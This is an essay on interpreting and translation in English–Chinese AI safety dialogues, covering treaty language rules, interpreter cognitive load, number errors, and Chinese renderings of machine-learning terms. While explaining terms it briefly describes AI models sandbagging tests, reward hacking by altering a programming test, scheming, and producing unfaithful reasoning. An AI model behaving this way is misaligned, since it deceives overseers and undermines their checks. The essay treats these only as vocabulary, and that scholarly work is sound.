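Article 33 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) covers treaties that states have adopted in two or more languages. Each text has equal authority unless the states agree that one prevails. Readers may presume that a term has the same meaning in every authentic text. If comparing the texts reveals a difference that the ordinary methods of interpretation cannot remove, readers must adopt the meaning that best reconciles the texts, in light of the treaty's object and purpose.

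Treaty drafters also distinguish authentic texts from official ones. IPPT's *Article 18*, a clause from an intellectual property treaty, makes six texts, including the Chinese and the English, "equally authentic" and lets the Director General issue "official" texts in other languages. By that standard, the "official Chinese translation" of the London statement would rank below an authentic text.

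Equal authority doesn't remove the difficulty. Hansen-Lohrey's *Reconciling divergent meanings in the interpretation of multilingual treaties* gives the example of "public order", a term in several international agreements that means different things in English, French and Arabic. Martino's *Determining Indeterminacy* argues that Article 33 offers only a "veneer of certainty". The Cambridge International Law Journal describes three claims that investors brought against Turkmenistan under its investment treaty with Turkey. The treaty's English and Russian texts had equal authority but seemed to differ on whether investors must go to the local courts first. None of the arbitrators spoke Russian, and the three tribunals reached three different conclusions.

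The Convention does not cover statements by scientists, because Articles 1 and 2 limit it to written agreements between states under international law (copy kept by UNHCR, the UN refugee agency). The scientists at Oxford and London represented no state and took on no legal obligations, so no court will ever have to choose between "should" and "must". Readers have to make that choice themselves, guided only by a label such as "English original". The signatories could easily add a line naming the version that prevails or giving both equal weight.

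### The case for drafting in English

Drafting in English saves money as well as time. A group that has three days to agree on a long technical text, without professional translators in the room, can hardly do so in two languages. A single text also lets everyone debate the same wording. If two texts are equally authentic, each change to one needs a matching change in the other and someone competent to check it. Six texts make fifteen pairs to compare. The Turkmenistan claims show what can happen when that check fails, even in a treaty written by lawyers.

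A parallel Chinese version would also not help a German or Japanese participant. Including third countries is politically difficult too because, as Guest and colleagues point out, India is the only one of the ten countries producing the most AI research that is not the United States, China or a clear American ally. Inviting more nationalities can therefore make the meeting feel tilted against the Chinese side, and working in English adds to that impression.

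The practical case for English seems strong enough for a group like the International Dialogues on AI Safety, since the Chinese signatories can read the draft. But the Chinese version need not come last. If a translator prepares it before the signing, a bilingual signatory can quickly catch a "may" that was translated as "will", and the translator can still ask the authors what they meant by "capacity".

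## How interpreters work and why technical speech overloads them

A translator working on a joint statement can stop at a word such as "capacity" and ask the drafters what they meant, but an interpreter in a booth has only two or three seconds before falling too far behind. Even excellent interpreters therefore make mistakes in sentences they could translate perfectly on paper, and technical speech makes these mistakes more likely.

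### The Effort Model

Simultaneous interpreters do several tasks at once. An interpreter working into Chinese hears an English phrase, works out its meaning and remembers it until they have heard enough of the sentence to begin. They then find a Chinese wording and say it. By that time the speaker is a phrase or two further on, so the interpreter has to listen to new English over their own voice while checking their Chinese for slips.

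The best-known account of why this goes wrong comes from Daniel Gile (1999), in *Testing the Effort Models’ tightrope hypothesis in simultaneous interpreting*. He is a conference interpreter himself, and he devised the Effort Models in the early 1980s to explain errors that poor language skills, ignorance of the subject or bad delivery could not easily account for. The model for simultaneous interpreting divides the work into three efforts: listening and analysis (*L*), short-term memory (*M*), and production of speech in the other language (*P*). Coordination (*C*) is the further attention that it takes to manage the three. All of them draw on one limited capacity, so the interpreter copes only as long as

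*L* + *M* + *P* + *C* ≤ *A*

where *A* is the capacity available at that moment. Gile warns that this is not a sum in the strict arithmetical sense. An interpreter can also fail below the limit by dividing attention badly, for instance by polishing one Chinese phrase while the next English one goes by unheard.

An error may therefore appear some way after its cause. An interpreter who puts extra attention into finding the Chinese for a difficult term may get the term right but leave out the easy phrase after it. Gile calls this a failure sequence. A bilingual scientist who listens only for the technical vocabulary could find all of it correct and miss the omission.

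Daniel Gile's "tightrope hypothesis" is that interpreters work close to the limit of their capacity most of the time, so even a surname or a moment's hesitation can cause a mistake. If they had plenty of capacity to spare, they would make mistakes only in hard passages.

### Evidence for and against the tightrope

To test this, Gile had ten professionals interpret a 100-second speech from English into French twice in a row. The speech was an answer that George Fisher, the new chief executive of Kodak, had given at a press conference. It was general and contained one technical term, which Gile translated for them beforehand. He counted only flagrant errors and omissions, and found them at 17 points in the speech. At eight of these points, only one or two of the ten interpreters went wrong, so the passage itself cannot have been very difficult. On the second attempt, six of the nine interpreters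 whose recordings he could use got something wrong that they had got right a minute or two earlier. They had evidently understood it and known how to say it in French, so the most likely explanation is a lapse of attention.

Two of those new errors would be serious in a discussion of risk. Fisher spoke of distributing pictures "in perhaps ways that are totally different". One interpreter left out "perhaps", and another replaced it with "certainly".

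Brain recordings also provide some evidence. In *Testing the efforts model of simultaneous interpreting*, Koshkin, Shtyrov and colleagues had nine professionals interpret speeches between English and Russian while short tones sounded in their headphones. An early brain response to the tones, which tends to be stronger when people attend to what they hear, was weaker when the interpreter had more words waiting to be interpreted. This fits the prediction that a fuller memory leaves less attention for listening. But Koshkin and colleagues acknowledge that the interpreters may have paid less attention only to the tones and as much as before to the speech. They also did not study the effort of speaking.

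Interpreters often describe their own difficulties in terms that match the Effort Models. In an experiment by Gumul, 108 of 120 interpreters made at least one such comment. These were about a tenth of all comments, however, and interpreters who learned the model in training may have learned to talk that way.

The main objection is that nobody can measure the quantities in the inequality, so a defender of the model can claim after any mistake that demand exceeded capacity. Van Paridon, Roelofs and Meyer (2019) write that it is not apparent how anyone might test the model, and that none of the few existing models of interpreting explains why performance breaks down when speech is fast. The idea of a single pool of attention also seems to have given way to the idea of several separate resources, according to Seeber and Amos (2023) in *Capacity, load, and effort in translation, interpreting and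 bilingualism*. On this view, two tasks interfere most when they need the same resource. Listening and speaking can even help each other. *A new perspective on models and theories of simultaneous interpreting* gives the example that bilingual people find it easier to name a picture when they have just understood the word for it in their other language.

Gile conceded in 1999 that his methods were too rough to validate the models. In the 2026 edition of his textbook (Gile 2026, *The Effort Models*), he calls them a "didactic construct", or teaching tool. It seems fair to use them that way here. The inequality cannot predict whether an interpreter will miss a particular word, but it suggests which kinds of speech will cause trouble, and researchers have checked many of those suggestions.

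### What makes speech hard to interpret

Speed is the most obvious difficulty. The United Nations recommends that delegates speak at 120 words a minute. Zhao and Pöchhacker (2025), in *Quality in simultaneous interpreting with text*, examined speeches that delegates read out in English at a UN committee on outer space and interpreters rendered into Chinese. Most of the speeches they timed averaged a little under 120 words a minute, but two averaged about 150.

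Discussion of AI can be faster still. *Machine interpreting competitiveness* (Ding, 2026), a study of interpreting from English into Chinese, used a 2023 speech on AI by Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, and a 2026 interview with Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Ding slowed both recordings by 10%, but Sunak still spoke at about 140 words a minute and Amodei at about 170, so Amodei's original pace was nearly 190. Spontaneous talk usually carries less information per word than a prepared speech, which may partly offset the speed.

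Officials in particular tend to read from a script, because their governments have approved the wording. Written sentences are denser, and a person reading aloud does not pause to think, so the interpreter has fewer gaps in which to catch up. Zhao and Pöchhacker compared one interpreter's work on two similar speeches, one with the script in the booth and one without. With the script, the interpreter was more accurate on names, numbers and terms, but was less fluent and ran a higher risk of losing critical information. Two speeches are too few to settle the matter, but the drawbacks may be due to reading, which adds another task to an already full load. Speakers also depart from their scripts. Zhao and Pöchhacker cite an experiment in which 24 professional interpreters relied heavily on the written version even when the speaker said something different.

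Names are difficult because an interpreter who misses part of one cannot work out the rest. In an early experiment, Gile found that interpreters often failed on both short names, such as "Cliff", and long ones, such as "Pacific Islands Development Commission". A short name is over before the interpreter notices it, and a long one takes a lot of attention to remember and rearrange. Acronyms combine the two problems, since they are short and stand for something long. Britain's AI Security Institute is AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is CAISI, so an interpreter who misses the "C" attributes an American finding to the British government.

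A strong accent takes up attention that the interpreter needs elsewhere. *Fluency in rendering numbers in simultaneous interpreting* (Kajzer-Wietrzny, Ivaska and Ferraresi, 2024) cites earlier work on the European Parliament, which found that interpreters were significantly less accurate with numbers when the speaker was not a native speaker. A Chinese scientist who speaks English out of politeness in a meeting with interpreters may therefore be harder to follow for everyone relying on the interpretation, and speaking Chinese might be kinder to them.

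Word order causes interpreters more difficulty between English and Chinese than between most European languages. In the English phrase "a model that hides its abilities during safety tests", "model" comes before its description. Chinese normally puts it last, as in 在安全测试中隐藏自身能力的模型, literally "in safety tests hide own abilities model". An interpreter working into Chinese has to remember "model" until the description is finished, or break the sentence into two short ones. In the other direction, a Chinese speaker may say 我们将对所有前沿模型进行评估, literally "we will toward all frontier models carry out evaluation". In English, "evaluate" comes straight after "we will", but the interpreter does not hear 评估 ("evaluation") until the end of the sentence.

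Gile cites a thesis by Andrew Dawrant on constructions like this second one. Dawrant found that interpreters working from Chinese avoid rearranging the sentence where they can, either by guessing what is coming or by keeping the Chinese order. Keeping the order can produce clumsy English, such as "With all frontier models, we will carry out evaluations", but the interpreter has less to hold in memory. Guessing is riskier when the speaker is a diplomat, because the last word may turn out to be "study" (研究) instead of "evaluation".

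### How often interpreters get numbers wrong

Numbers are the best-studied difficulty. An interpreter who half-hears the adjective in "a serious incident" can usually guess something close from context, but context doesn't show whether the speaker said 3.7% or 37%, and the interpreter can't paraphrase either number. *Simultaneous interpretation of numbers and the impact of technological support* (Desmet, Vandierendonck and Defrancq, 2018) reviews earlier studies and adds an experiment with ten students.

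| Interpreters and setting | Share of numbers wrong or missing |
|---|---|
| Professionals in an experiment, slower speech | Nearly 30% |
| Professionals in the same experiment, faster speech | 43% |
| 28 professionals in another experiment | About 40% |
| Students in the experiment by Desmet and colleagues | 43.5% |
| Professionals at work in the European Parliament | About 18% |

The Parliament's figure is probably the best guide to a well-organised meeting, because interpreters there work with a colleague in the booth who can write numbers down for them, while interpreters in experiments usually sit alone. Some of the failures are also harmless. Desmet and colleagues include rounding among their categories, such as saying "around 50" for 47. This may be a sensible tactic, but saying 470 for 47 is a different kind of mistake. Kajzer-Wietrzny and colleagues suggest that interpreters may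 omit things deliberately to save effort, whereas they make outright errors without noticing, and these more likely reflect overload. Errors are also worse for listeners, who can at least sometimes tell when something has been left out.

None of these figures comes from interpreting between English and Chinese, where the rate for large numbers could well be higher because interpreters also have to convert between units of a thousand and units of ten thousand.

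In the experiment by Desmet and colleagues, the students' error rate fell from 43.5% to 13.5% when a screen showed each number as soon as the speaker had said it. The students already knew how to say the numbers in Dutch, so most of their mistakes without the screen must have come from the strain of hearing and remembering the numbers. However, they always had the screen in the last two speeches, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

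Error rates for technical terms are harder to find. In a small study by Tammasrisawat and Rangponsumrit, four trainees made fewer errors and omissions with terms when they had support from speech recognition software. Even an interpreter who hears a new machine-learning term perfectly may have no Chinese word for it, or may know a word that means something else, which doesn't happen with a number like "340 million".

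### Seven words, a figure and two unfamiliar terms

Seeber and Amos put a comfortable natural speaking rate at 150 to 160 words a minute and write that interpreters generally stay no more than two to three seconds behind the speaker. At 150 words a minute, an interpreter three seconds behind is holding seven or eight words in memory, which is manageable if they form a familiar phrase.

Suppose a researcher says, "Our linear probe flagged sandbagging in three point seven percent of runs, and perhaps fewer in real use." A linear probe is a tool for reading information from a model's internal activity, and sandbagging is deliberate underperformance in a test. When the interpreter begins to speak, the researcher is already partway through the figure. The interpreter has to catch "three point seven", which is impossible to guess, while searching for the Chinese for "linear probe". Chinese word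 order would also put the percentage before the verb "flagged", so the interpreter has to remember "sandbagging" until after saying the figure.

If each term takes the interpreter an extra two seconds, the lag grows from three seconds to seven, which leaves the interpreter 17 or 18 words behind. The researcher has by then finished the sentence and started another. Desmet and colleagues cite an observation that interpreters typically get numbers wrong when they are more than three or four seconds behind, so the interpreter may get the figure wrong. The interpreter may also miss "perhaps fewer in real use", which the researcher said while the interpreter was busy with the terms.

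Koshkin and colleagues compare this lag to a debt that becomes hard to handle beyond a certain size. The interpreter can try to catch up by talking faster. At 180 words a minute, the interpreter gains only half a word a second on the researcher, so making up the ten extra words takes 20 seconds, during which the researcher says another 50. The interpreter can also catch up immediately by dropping ten words. The two-second delays are an assumption, and English and Chinese words do not correspond one to one, but the example shows why one unfamiliar term can make the interpreter lose more than the term itself.

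*Bridging the Usability Gap* (Fantinuoli, 2026) points out that professional interpreters simplify, reformulate and omit on purpose, and sometimes ask the speaker to clarify, so that listeners still get the speaker's meaning. The people who interpreted Sunak and Amodei for Ding did much the same, keeping the thread of the argument by leaving some things out and restructuring others. But neither recording was dense with specialist terms, and it is easier to decide what to leave out of a politician's speech than out of a paper on how to detect deception in a neural network.

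### The time cost of consecutive interpreting

In consecutive interpreting, the interpreter doesn't have to listen and speak at once. Word order also causes less trouble, because the interpreter hears the whole sentence before starting to translate it.

Taking notes adds to the difficulty because writing a word takes longer than saying it. In one of Gile's classroom experiments, students who took notes missed more proper names than students who only listened. Experienced interpreters use symbols and abbreviations to keep up. Interpreters hardly need notes when they work a sentence or two at a time, as untrained bilinguals often do.

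The greater drawback is lost time. Interpretation roughly halves the talk, so a 90-minute session at 150 words a minute holds 6,750 words instead of 13,500. Ten participants who share the time equally get four and a half minutes each instead of nine, and a five-minute presentation with five minutes of questions takes 20 minutes. A good interpreter can be briefer than the speaker. If the interpretation takes three-quarters as long as the original, the session holds about 51 minutes of original speech. These figures leave out the time lost in stopping and starting, and Guest and colleagues warn that waiting for each interpretation adds friction to the conversation.

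Some of that waiting is useful. When an American speaks for two minutes through a consecutive interpreter, a Chinese official who understands English hears the whole remark, then has about two more minutes to think while the interpreter repeats it in Chinese. The official can compare the two versions, correct the interpreter, and plan a reply. Some officials with fluent English still prefer to work through interpreters, partly for this reason and partly because they are less likely to concede something by accident when speaking their own language.

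American participants rarely have this advantage because few of them understand Chinese. They learn what the official said only as the interpreter delivers it, and everyone expects them to respond as soon as the interpreter finishes. They can plan while the interpreter translates their own words into Chinese, but by then they have committed themselves to what they said. In a negotiation over a joint text, the side with more bilingual members gets more time to think in the same 90 minutes.

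The extra time is most useful when exact wording matters and least useful when people are trying out ideas. A scientist who wants to interrupt to ask "do you mean during training or afterwards?" will hesitate if the question and its answer take four turns instead of two. Official talks with a short agenda have time for the extra turns, but a scientific workshop with three days to cover a dozen research problems probably does not.

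### Why specialist interpreters are scarce

Interpreters at AI safety talks need more than fluency in two languages. When they work with governments, they need discretion and a knowledge of official phrasing, so that a deliberately vague phrase stays vague in the other language. For technical sessions, they need to know enough machine learning to follow an argument between specialists. Guest and colleagues advise organisers to look for interpreters who know the subject as well as the languages, but there are good reasons to expect few such people.

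Interpreters seldom specialise in a field as narrow as AI safety. Xu (2015) writes that they often have to work in a wide range of fields, with limited time to prepare for each new topic. AI safety dialogues would not provide enough work to live on. At three days a meeting, the International Dialogues on AI Safety would have offered an interpreter roughly fifteen days of work in about three years. Someone who can follow machine-learning research in both English and Chinese can also earn far more at an AI company. The field's vocabulary has also changed so much that anyone who learned it five years ago has had to relearn much of it.

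Confidentiality further limits the choice of interpreters. Each side must trust the interpreter with private discussions, and a government may insist on using its own staff, who are more likely to have experience in trade or security than in neural networks. Simultaneous interpreting also needs at least two people in the booth, who take turns because they tire quickly. If only one of them knows machine learning, the quality of the interpreting changes each time they swap, about every half hour. Nobody appears to have counted how many interpreters have expertise in machine learning.

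The shortage matters because subject knowledge gives interpreters vocabulary and also helps them judge what to leave out. Ding cites an experiment in which professional interpreters outperformed students although their general working memory was no larger. The researchers attributed this partly to skill in picking out the more important ideas. In the example of the linear probe, an interpreter who has fallen behind must leave something out. One who understands the experiment might drop "in real use" and keep "perhaps fewer", or shorten the name of the tool. One who doesn't can only guess, and a hesitant phrase at the end of a sentence looks like the safest thing to drop.

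### When a participant interprets

Many dialogues use a cheaper solution, in which a bilingual participant, usually a Chinese scientist with an American doctorate, steps in when the interpreter gets stuck or when there is no interpreter. The terminology improves immediately, because a scientist who has published on the subject knows what colleagues in Beijing call a technique, including when they just use the English word. The scientist can also tell when a speaker has misspoken.

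Neutrality is harder to guarantee with scientists as interpreters. Suppose a Chinese official responds to a proposal with 需要进一步研究, "this needs further study", which can be a polite refusal or a plain description of the next step. A scientist who favours the proposal may make the answer sound warmer than it was, perhaps without meaning to, and one who has to work with the official afterwards may prefer to make it sound safer. Professional interpreters face the same choice and also work for one side in official talks, but they have no position of their own on the proposal, and listeners know their role. When a scientist interprets, the Americans cannot easily tell whether an explanatory aside came from the official or from the scientist.

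A scientist who is putting other people's arguments into English also cannot take part in the discussion, because interpreting leaves too little attention to work out a reply. A delegation of six loses one member while this goes on, and probably the one best placed to notice that the two sides are using a word differently. Organisers may give the job to a doctoral student instead, which takes less away from the discussion, but a student may not dare to stop a former minister and ask what a sentence meant.

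The loss is much smaller if the scientist only helps with words. A professional interpreter who hesitates over a term can ask the scientist for the Chinese and carry on, and the scientist can rejoin the argument a few seconds later. This is easy in consecutive interpreting, where the interpreter sits with the participants. An interpreter in a booth would have to stop speaking to ask, while the speaker continued to the next sentence.

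## Machine-learning terms that are hard to interpret between English and Chinese

Some English machine-learning terms have three Chinese translations in use and others have none, so even a bilingual scientist may hesitate when an interpreter asks for the Chinese word. A term can also have a standard Chinese equivalent that means something else outside the field, so an interpreter can choose the right word and still mislead listeners who don't work in machine learning.

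An interpreter who meets such a term can pick one meaning, explain the idea in ordinary words, keep the English word, or ask the speaker. Asking is safest but rarely possible from a booth, and explaining takes seconds that a simultaneous interpreter may not have. The least harmful choice depends on what makes the term difficult.

### Safety and security

Chinese has one everyday word, 安全 (ānquán), for both "safety" and "security", which English-speaking engineers treat as separate. Zhao Xingyu (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, borrows a simple distinction: safety concerns the harm a system may do to its surroundings, and security concerns the harm its surroundings may do to the system. An AI model that recommends a fatal drug dose is a safety problem, and a spy who copies the model is a security problem.

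"Safety" and "security" are both usually translated into Chinese as 安全 (ānquán). If an American participant says, "This is a safety problem, not a security problem," the word-for-word translation is 这是安全问题，不是安全问题, which contradicts itself. The interpreter has to paraphrase, for example by saying that the system itself may hurt people and that nobody is attacking it. The same problem occurs with names. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, to put more weight on national security and crime. If a translator uses 安全 in both names, Chinese readers won't see the change.

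When a Chinese speaker says 安全 (ānquán), the word in front of it often shows whether it means "safety" or "security". 网络安全 (wǎngluò ānquán, "network ānquán") is cybersecurity, and 功能安全 (gōngnéng ānquán, "function ānquán") is functional safety, which deals with dangerous malfunctions. But 人工智能安全 (réngōng zhìnéng ānquán, "AI ānquán") could mean either AI safety or AI security. The Communist Party's translators had time to choose their words for the policy decision that the Party's leaders adopted in July 2024, and they translated 安全 in three ways within a few lines. Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, quotes the official English version, which has "biosafety and biosecurity" for 生物安全, "cybersecurity" for 网络安全 and "the safety of artificial intelligence" for 人工智能安全.

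Other translators disagree on whether to write "safety" or "security". TC260, China's national standards committee on cybersecurity, titled its own English version of a set of AI guidelines the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). When the second version came out in September 2025, CADE's *China releases version 2.0 of AI security governance framework* used "security" instead. That page still has the words "ChatGPT said" above the text. In China Daily, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) used "safety", above a link to another report about a "security governance framework". An American preparing for a dialogue could easily take these for two separate policies.

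The Chinese word 安全 can mean "safety" or "security". An interpreter working into English may choose the wrong one, and listeners who rely on the English won't know there was a choice. Sheehan writes "safety/security" where the Chinese is ambiguous, but an interpreter can't use a slash in speech. Saying "safety and security" can make an offer sound broader than it was. A Chinese official who proposed joint work on 安全 testing, meaning tests for dangerous behaviour, would seem to have offered to discuss network defences as well. If a commitment depends on the word, the interpreter should ask which meaning is intended, although the official may have chosen a vague word on purpose.

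Zhao Xingyu wants Chinese computer scientists to keep 安全 for safety and use 安保 (ānbǎo, "safeguarding") for security. Laws and standards would keep their official names, and authors would put the English in brackets the first time they used a term. The proposal is sensible for documents, but in speech 安保 makes most people think of guards and police protection. An interpreter who used it without explanation might seem to be talking about the physical security of a data centre. Zhao Xingyu admits that the word sounds odd in computing but points out that "firewall" also came from outside the field.

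Even when a term is translated correctly, the two governments differ in what they count as dangerous. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that key parts of the Chinese state's view of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". Siddiqui and colleagues found a milder example in tests by a Chinese government think tank, which put hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. The think tank later renamed the category. In American documents, the question was instead whether AI would make a chemical or biological weapon easier to build than it already was. Two delegations could agree to test models for chemical risks and still have different tests in mind.

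### Ordinary words with a technical meaning

Machine-learning researchers have taken many of their terms from everyday English, and Chinese researchers have often done the same with everyday Chinese.

| English term | Meaning in machine learning | Usual Chinese | What a non-specialist may hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Making a model pursue the goals people intend | 对齐 (duìqí) | Lining things up, such as rows of text |
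| Agent | An AI system that carries out tasks over many steps by itself | 智能体 (zhìnéngtǐ) or 代理 (dàilǐ) | An "intelligent body", or a representative |
| Weights | The numbers inside a model that training adjusts | 权重 (quánzhòng) | How much each factor counts |
| Faithful | Of written reasoning: showing how the model really reached its answer | 忠实 (zhōngshí) | True or loyal |

A mistake with one of these words usually produces a sentence that makes sense, so nobody asks about it. In diplomatic English, "alignment" means agreement between governments. An interpreter with a diplomatic background may render "we need better alignment before release" as a call for the two sides to coordinate (协调一致, xiétiáo yīzhì) before anyone releases a model. The Chinese delegation would then mistake a technical remark for a diplomatic proposal.

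"Agent" is easier to mistranslate than most terms. 代理人 (dàilǐrén) means an agent in the legal sense, but it is also the "proxy" in "proxy war". If an interpreter used it in "autonomous agents attacked the network", the sentence could sound like an accusation against another country's hired hackers. In a session on biological weapons, an "agent" is a germ or a toxin. Within machine learning, 代理 (dàilǐ) is used for both "agent" and "proxy", a measurable stand-in for what people actually want. A Chinese AI-written summary on traeai uses it for "agent", while a Chinese version of a research abstract on the site ChatPaper uses it for "proxy". A translation that used it for both would turn "the agent maximises a proxy objective" into 代理最大化代理目标, where the same word stands for the agent and the proxy. 智能体 (zhìnéngtǐ) avoids this confusion, and Guangming Daily (2026) reports that China's national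 committee for scientific terminology put it on its list of the year's research terms in November.

权重 is the correct term for weights, and Zhao Xingyu uses it in the phrase 模型权重保护, "model-weight protection". A company that has "opened its weights" (开放权重) has let other people download its model and can't take it back. But an official who hears the phrase might think that the company has explained how it ranks things, because officials also know 权重 from economics and statistics, and Chinese rules of 2021 require online services to tell users about the rules behind their recommendations, as Siddiqui and colleagues note.

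The simplest remedy is for interpreters to use the technical word and add a short gloss the first time, such as "the weights, meaning the model itself". The gloss takes a second or two and is slightly imprecise. Explaining the idea every time instead of using the term is worse, because specialists may not recognise what is being described and may think the speaker is avoiding the term.

### Near-synonyms

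Many researchers use "interpretability" for the study of how a model works internally, and "explainability" for giving people understandable reasons for what it does. The American glossary published by Brookings (2024) defines explainability similarly, as evidence or reasons that users can understand and that reflect the system's actual process. Chinese generally uses 可解释性 (kějiěshìxìng, "ability to be explained") for both. A Chinese regulator who offers to cooperate on 可解释性 may want companies to justify decisions to their customers, while an American scientist who hears "interpretability" may expect joint research on the internal workings of neural networks.

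Some people who work in English don't distinguish interpretability from explainability either. Siddiqui and colleagues put them in one category and found that American documents were more optimistic about using them in governance, while Chinese documents tended to describe the lack of them as an inherent problem of AI. An interpreter should therefore not add a distinction that the speaker did not make. If the speaker is contrasting the two, the interpreter can say "studying the model's internal workings" and "giving users reasons" in either language, though these phrases take several more words.

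"Evaluation" and "assessment" can also end up as the same word in Chinese, because 评估 (pínggū) is a normal translation of both. In AI policy, a model evaluation usually measures what a model can do, and a risk assessment judges what harm might follow. Siddiqui and colleagues found moderate overlap between American and Chinese documents on model evaluation and weak overlap on risk assessment. If an interpreter uses 评估 alone for both, the two sides may seem closer than they are. The interpreter can easily avoid this by saying 模型评估 ("model pínggū") or 风险评估 ("risk pínggū"), which are both ordinary phrases, but has to recognize which one the speaker means.

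Chinese has different words for "reliability" (performing as required without failure) and "robustness" (keeping up that performance when conditions change). Reliability is 可靠性 (kěkàoxìng, "dependability"), which anyone understands. Engineers often call robustness 鲁棒性 (lǔbàngxìng), which is opaque because it imitates the sound of "robust" with characters that mean "rough" and "stick". Officials are more likely to understand 稳健性 (wěnjiànxìng, "steadiness"), but some of them may take it to mean much the same as reliability.

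### New terms with several Chinese versions

Reward hacking is when a model earns a high score without doing the task the score was supposed to measure. Unsloth's *RL 奖励黑客*, a Chinese guide to training models, gives the example of a model that passes a programming test by changing the test. The guide's title uses 奖励黑客 (jiǎnglì hēikè), "reward hacker", for this, and its text also uses 回报操纵 (huíbào cāozòng), "manipulation of returns". *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey by a team at Fudan University in Shanghai, was written in English. ChatPaper's Chinese version of its abstract uses 奖励破解 (jiǎnglì pòjiě), "reward cracking", as in cracking a code.

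Some of the text on these pages is machine-written, so they are weak evidence of what Chinese researchers say to one another, but an interpreter preparing the night before will find pages like these. Each translation can mislead. 黑客 normally means a person who breaks into computers, and 回报操纵 could be taken for a stock-market crime. If one Chinese speaker says 奖励破解 and the next says 回报操纵, an interpreter who translates both literally will make one problem sound like two.

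"Scheming" is harder, because the choice of Chinese word also affects how alarming the behavior sounds. Researchers use the term for a model that secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate. 密谋 (mìmóu, "plot in secret") keeps the secrecy but suggests several conspirators. 谋划 (móuhuà, "plan") is mild enough that an official might use it for a good development strategy. For "sandbagging", the literal translation, 沙袋 (shādài, "sandbag"), brings to mind floods or boxing practice. 隐藏实力 (yǐncáng shílì, "hide one's real strength") is much clearer, though the interpreter may have to add that the model does this during a test.

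"Assurance" covers the testing, audits and arguments that support a claim about an AI system. It has no settled Chinese translation. Zhao Xingyu finds no generally accepted equivalent in China's 2022 national standard for AI terms and provisionally uses 保障 (bǎozhàng), which can also mean a guarantee. With that translation, an American company that offers "safety assurance" would seem to be promising that its model is safe.

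For new terms, the best choice is probably a plain Chinese phrase followed by the English word, as in "隐藏实力, sandbagging". Specialists recognise the English, other listeners understand the Chinese, and both can look the term up in the papers. This takes longer, and interpreters have to keep using the same phrase, because listeners may take a new paraphrase for a new subject.

### English words in Chinese speech

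Chinese researchers often leave the word "token" in English. A token is one of the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Earlier Chinese translations included 代币 (dàibì, "substitute coin"), a cryptocurrency term, and 令牌 (lìngpái, "command tablet"), a computer-access term, according to *Token还是词元* (AlphaBits, 2026), a self-published article. In March 2026 the head of the National Data Administration used 词元 (cíyuán, "word unit"), and *Token中文名定了:词元* (网易, 2026) treated it as the official name. The terminology committee also put 词元 on its November list.

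The English word is still in use. Users of the Youdao dictionary looked up "Token" 17.32 million times in 2026, according to 北京青年报's *读懂年度词汇“Token”蕴含的创新情怀* (2026), so many people were coming across it without being sure what it meant. People's Daily (2026) describes a "letter barrier" of terms like AI, LLM and Token, which some people use fluently and others only half understand.

A commentary on the newspaper's website also treats this as a political question. According to 香港中通社's *中國官媒：用“Token”還是“詞元”事關科技話語權* (2026), it argues that untranslated terms make new technology harder for the public to understand and leave foreigners with the power to define it. The commentary accepts English terms in international academic exchange but calls for 词元 and 智能体 in teaching, the media and policy at home. An AI safety dialogue is an international exchange that may include officials who make policy at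 home, so an interpreter cannot tell from this rule which word to use.

An interpreter who keeps "token" or "RLHF" in English when speaking Chinese saves time and avoids a wrong guess. But some listeners won't know the word, and they are often the senior ones, who may not want to ask. When working into English, the interpreter has to recognise an English word spoken with Chinese pronunciation in the middle of a Chinese sentence. The new official Chinese terms carry a small risk too, because an interpreter who has never come across 词元 may say "word unit", which an American engineer might not recognise as a token.

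### One sentence, three versions

Suppose a researcher reports: "After reinforcement learning the model's chain of thought was less faithful, and red-teaming found more reward hacking."

Reinforcement learning is training that scores what a model does and adjusts the model to score higher. The chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. Red-teaming means trying to make a model misbehave in order to find its faults. So the researcher has said that, after this training, the model's written reasoning became a worse guide to how it reached its answers, and that testers trying to make it misbehave found more cases of it gaming its scores.

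| Version | Chinese | Back into English |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 强化学习之后，模型的思想链条不那么忠诚了，红队发现了更多奖励黑客。 | After intensified study, the model's chain of ideas was less loyal, and the red team found more reward hackers. |
| Expert | 经过强化学习训练后，模型的思维链忠实度下降，红队测试发现了更多奖励破解行为。 | After reinforcement learning training, the faithfulness of the model's chain of thought fell, and red-team testing found more reward-cracking behaviour. |
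| Plain | 训练后，模型写出的推理过程更难反映它得出答案的真正原因；测试人员故意诱导它犯错时，还发现了更多钻评分规则空子、没有真正完成任务的情况。 | After training, the reasoning the model wrote was less likely to reflect the real reasons for its answers. When testers deliberately tried to lead it astray, they also found more cases of it exploiting loopholes in the scoring rules without really completing the task. |

The literal version is bad, but an official could make sense of it. 强化学习 (qiánghuà xuéxí) is the correct term for reinforcement learning, but in a government office it can also mean stepping up one's study of a policy. 思想 (sīxiǎng) is the "thought" in "Mao Zedong Thought", and 忠诚 (zhōngchéng) is loyalty to a person or a cause. The official may conclude that the model has become politically unreliable and hackers have attacked it. Chinese regulators already deal with both problems, so the official has little reason to suspect a mistake.

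A Chinese machine-learning researcher would understand the expert version at once. An official would gather only that something had fallen and that a test had found more of something bad. "Red team" (红队, hóngduì) may mislead a retired general, because in Chinese military exercises red is normally the home side and blue plays the enemy.

The plain version gives the official the substance, but it has 62 characters compared with 35. At about four characters a second, it takes nearly seven seconds longer to say, and a simultaneous interpreter could easily miss that much of the next sentence. It also drops the name of the training method, so a specialist who wanted to know whether reinforcement learning was to blame would have to ask. All three versions keep "found more". Shortening this to "the model cheats more" would turn a count of what the testers found into a claim about how often the model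 cheats, when the testers may just have looked harder.

### When context is enough

Specialists easily understand most of these terms in literal translation. A researcher who hears 奖励黑客 (literally "reward hacker") in a talk about training will know it means reward hacking, and the slides probably show the English term. Chinese researchers also know most of the English terms from reading papers. In a technical session for specialists, an interpreter can therefore use either the literal translation or the English term.

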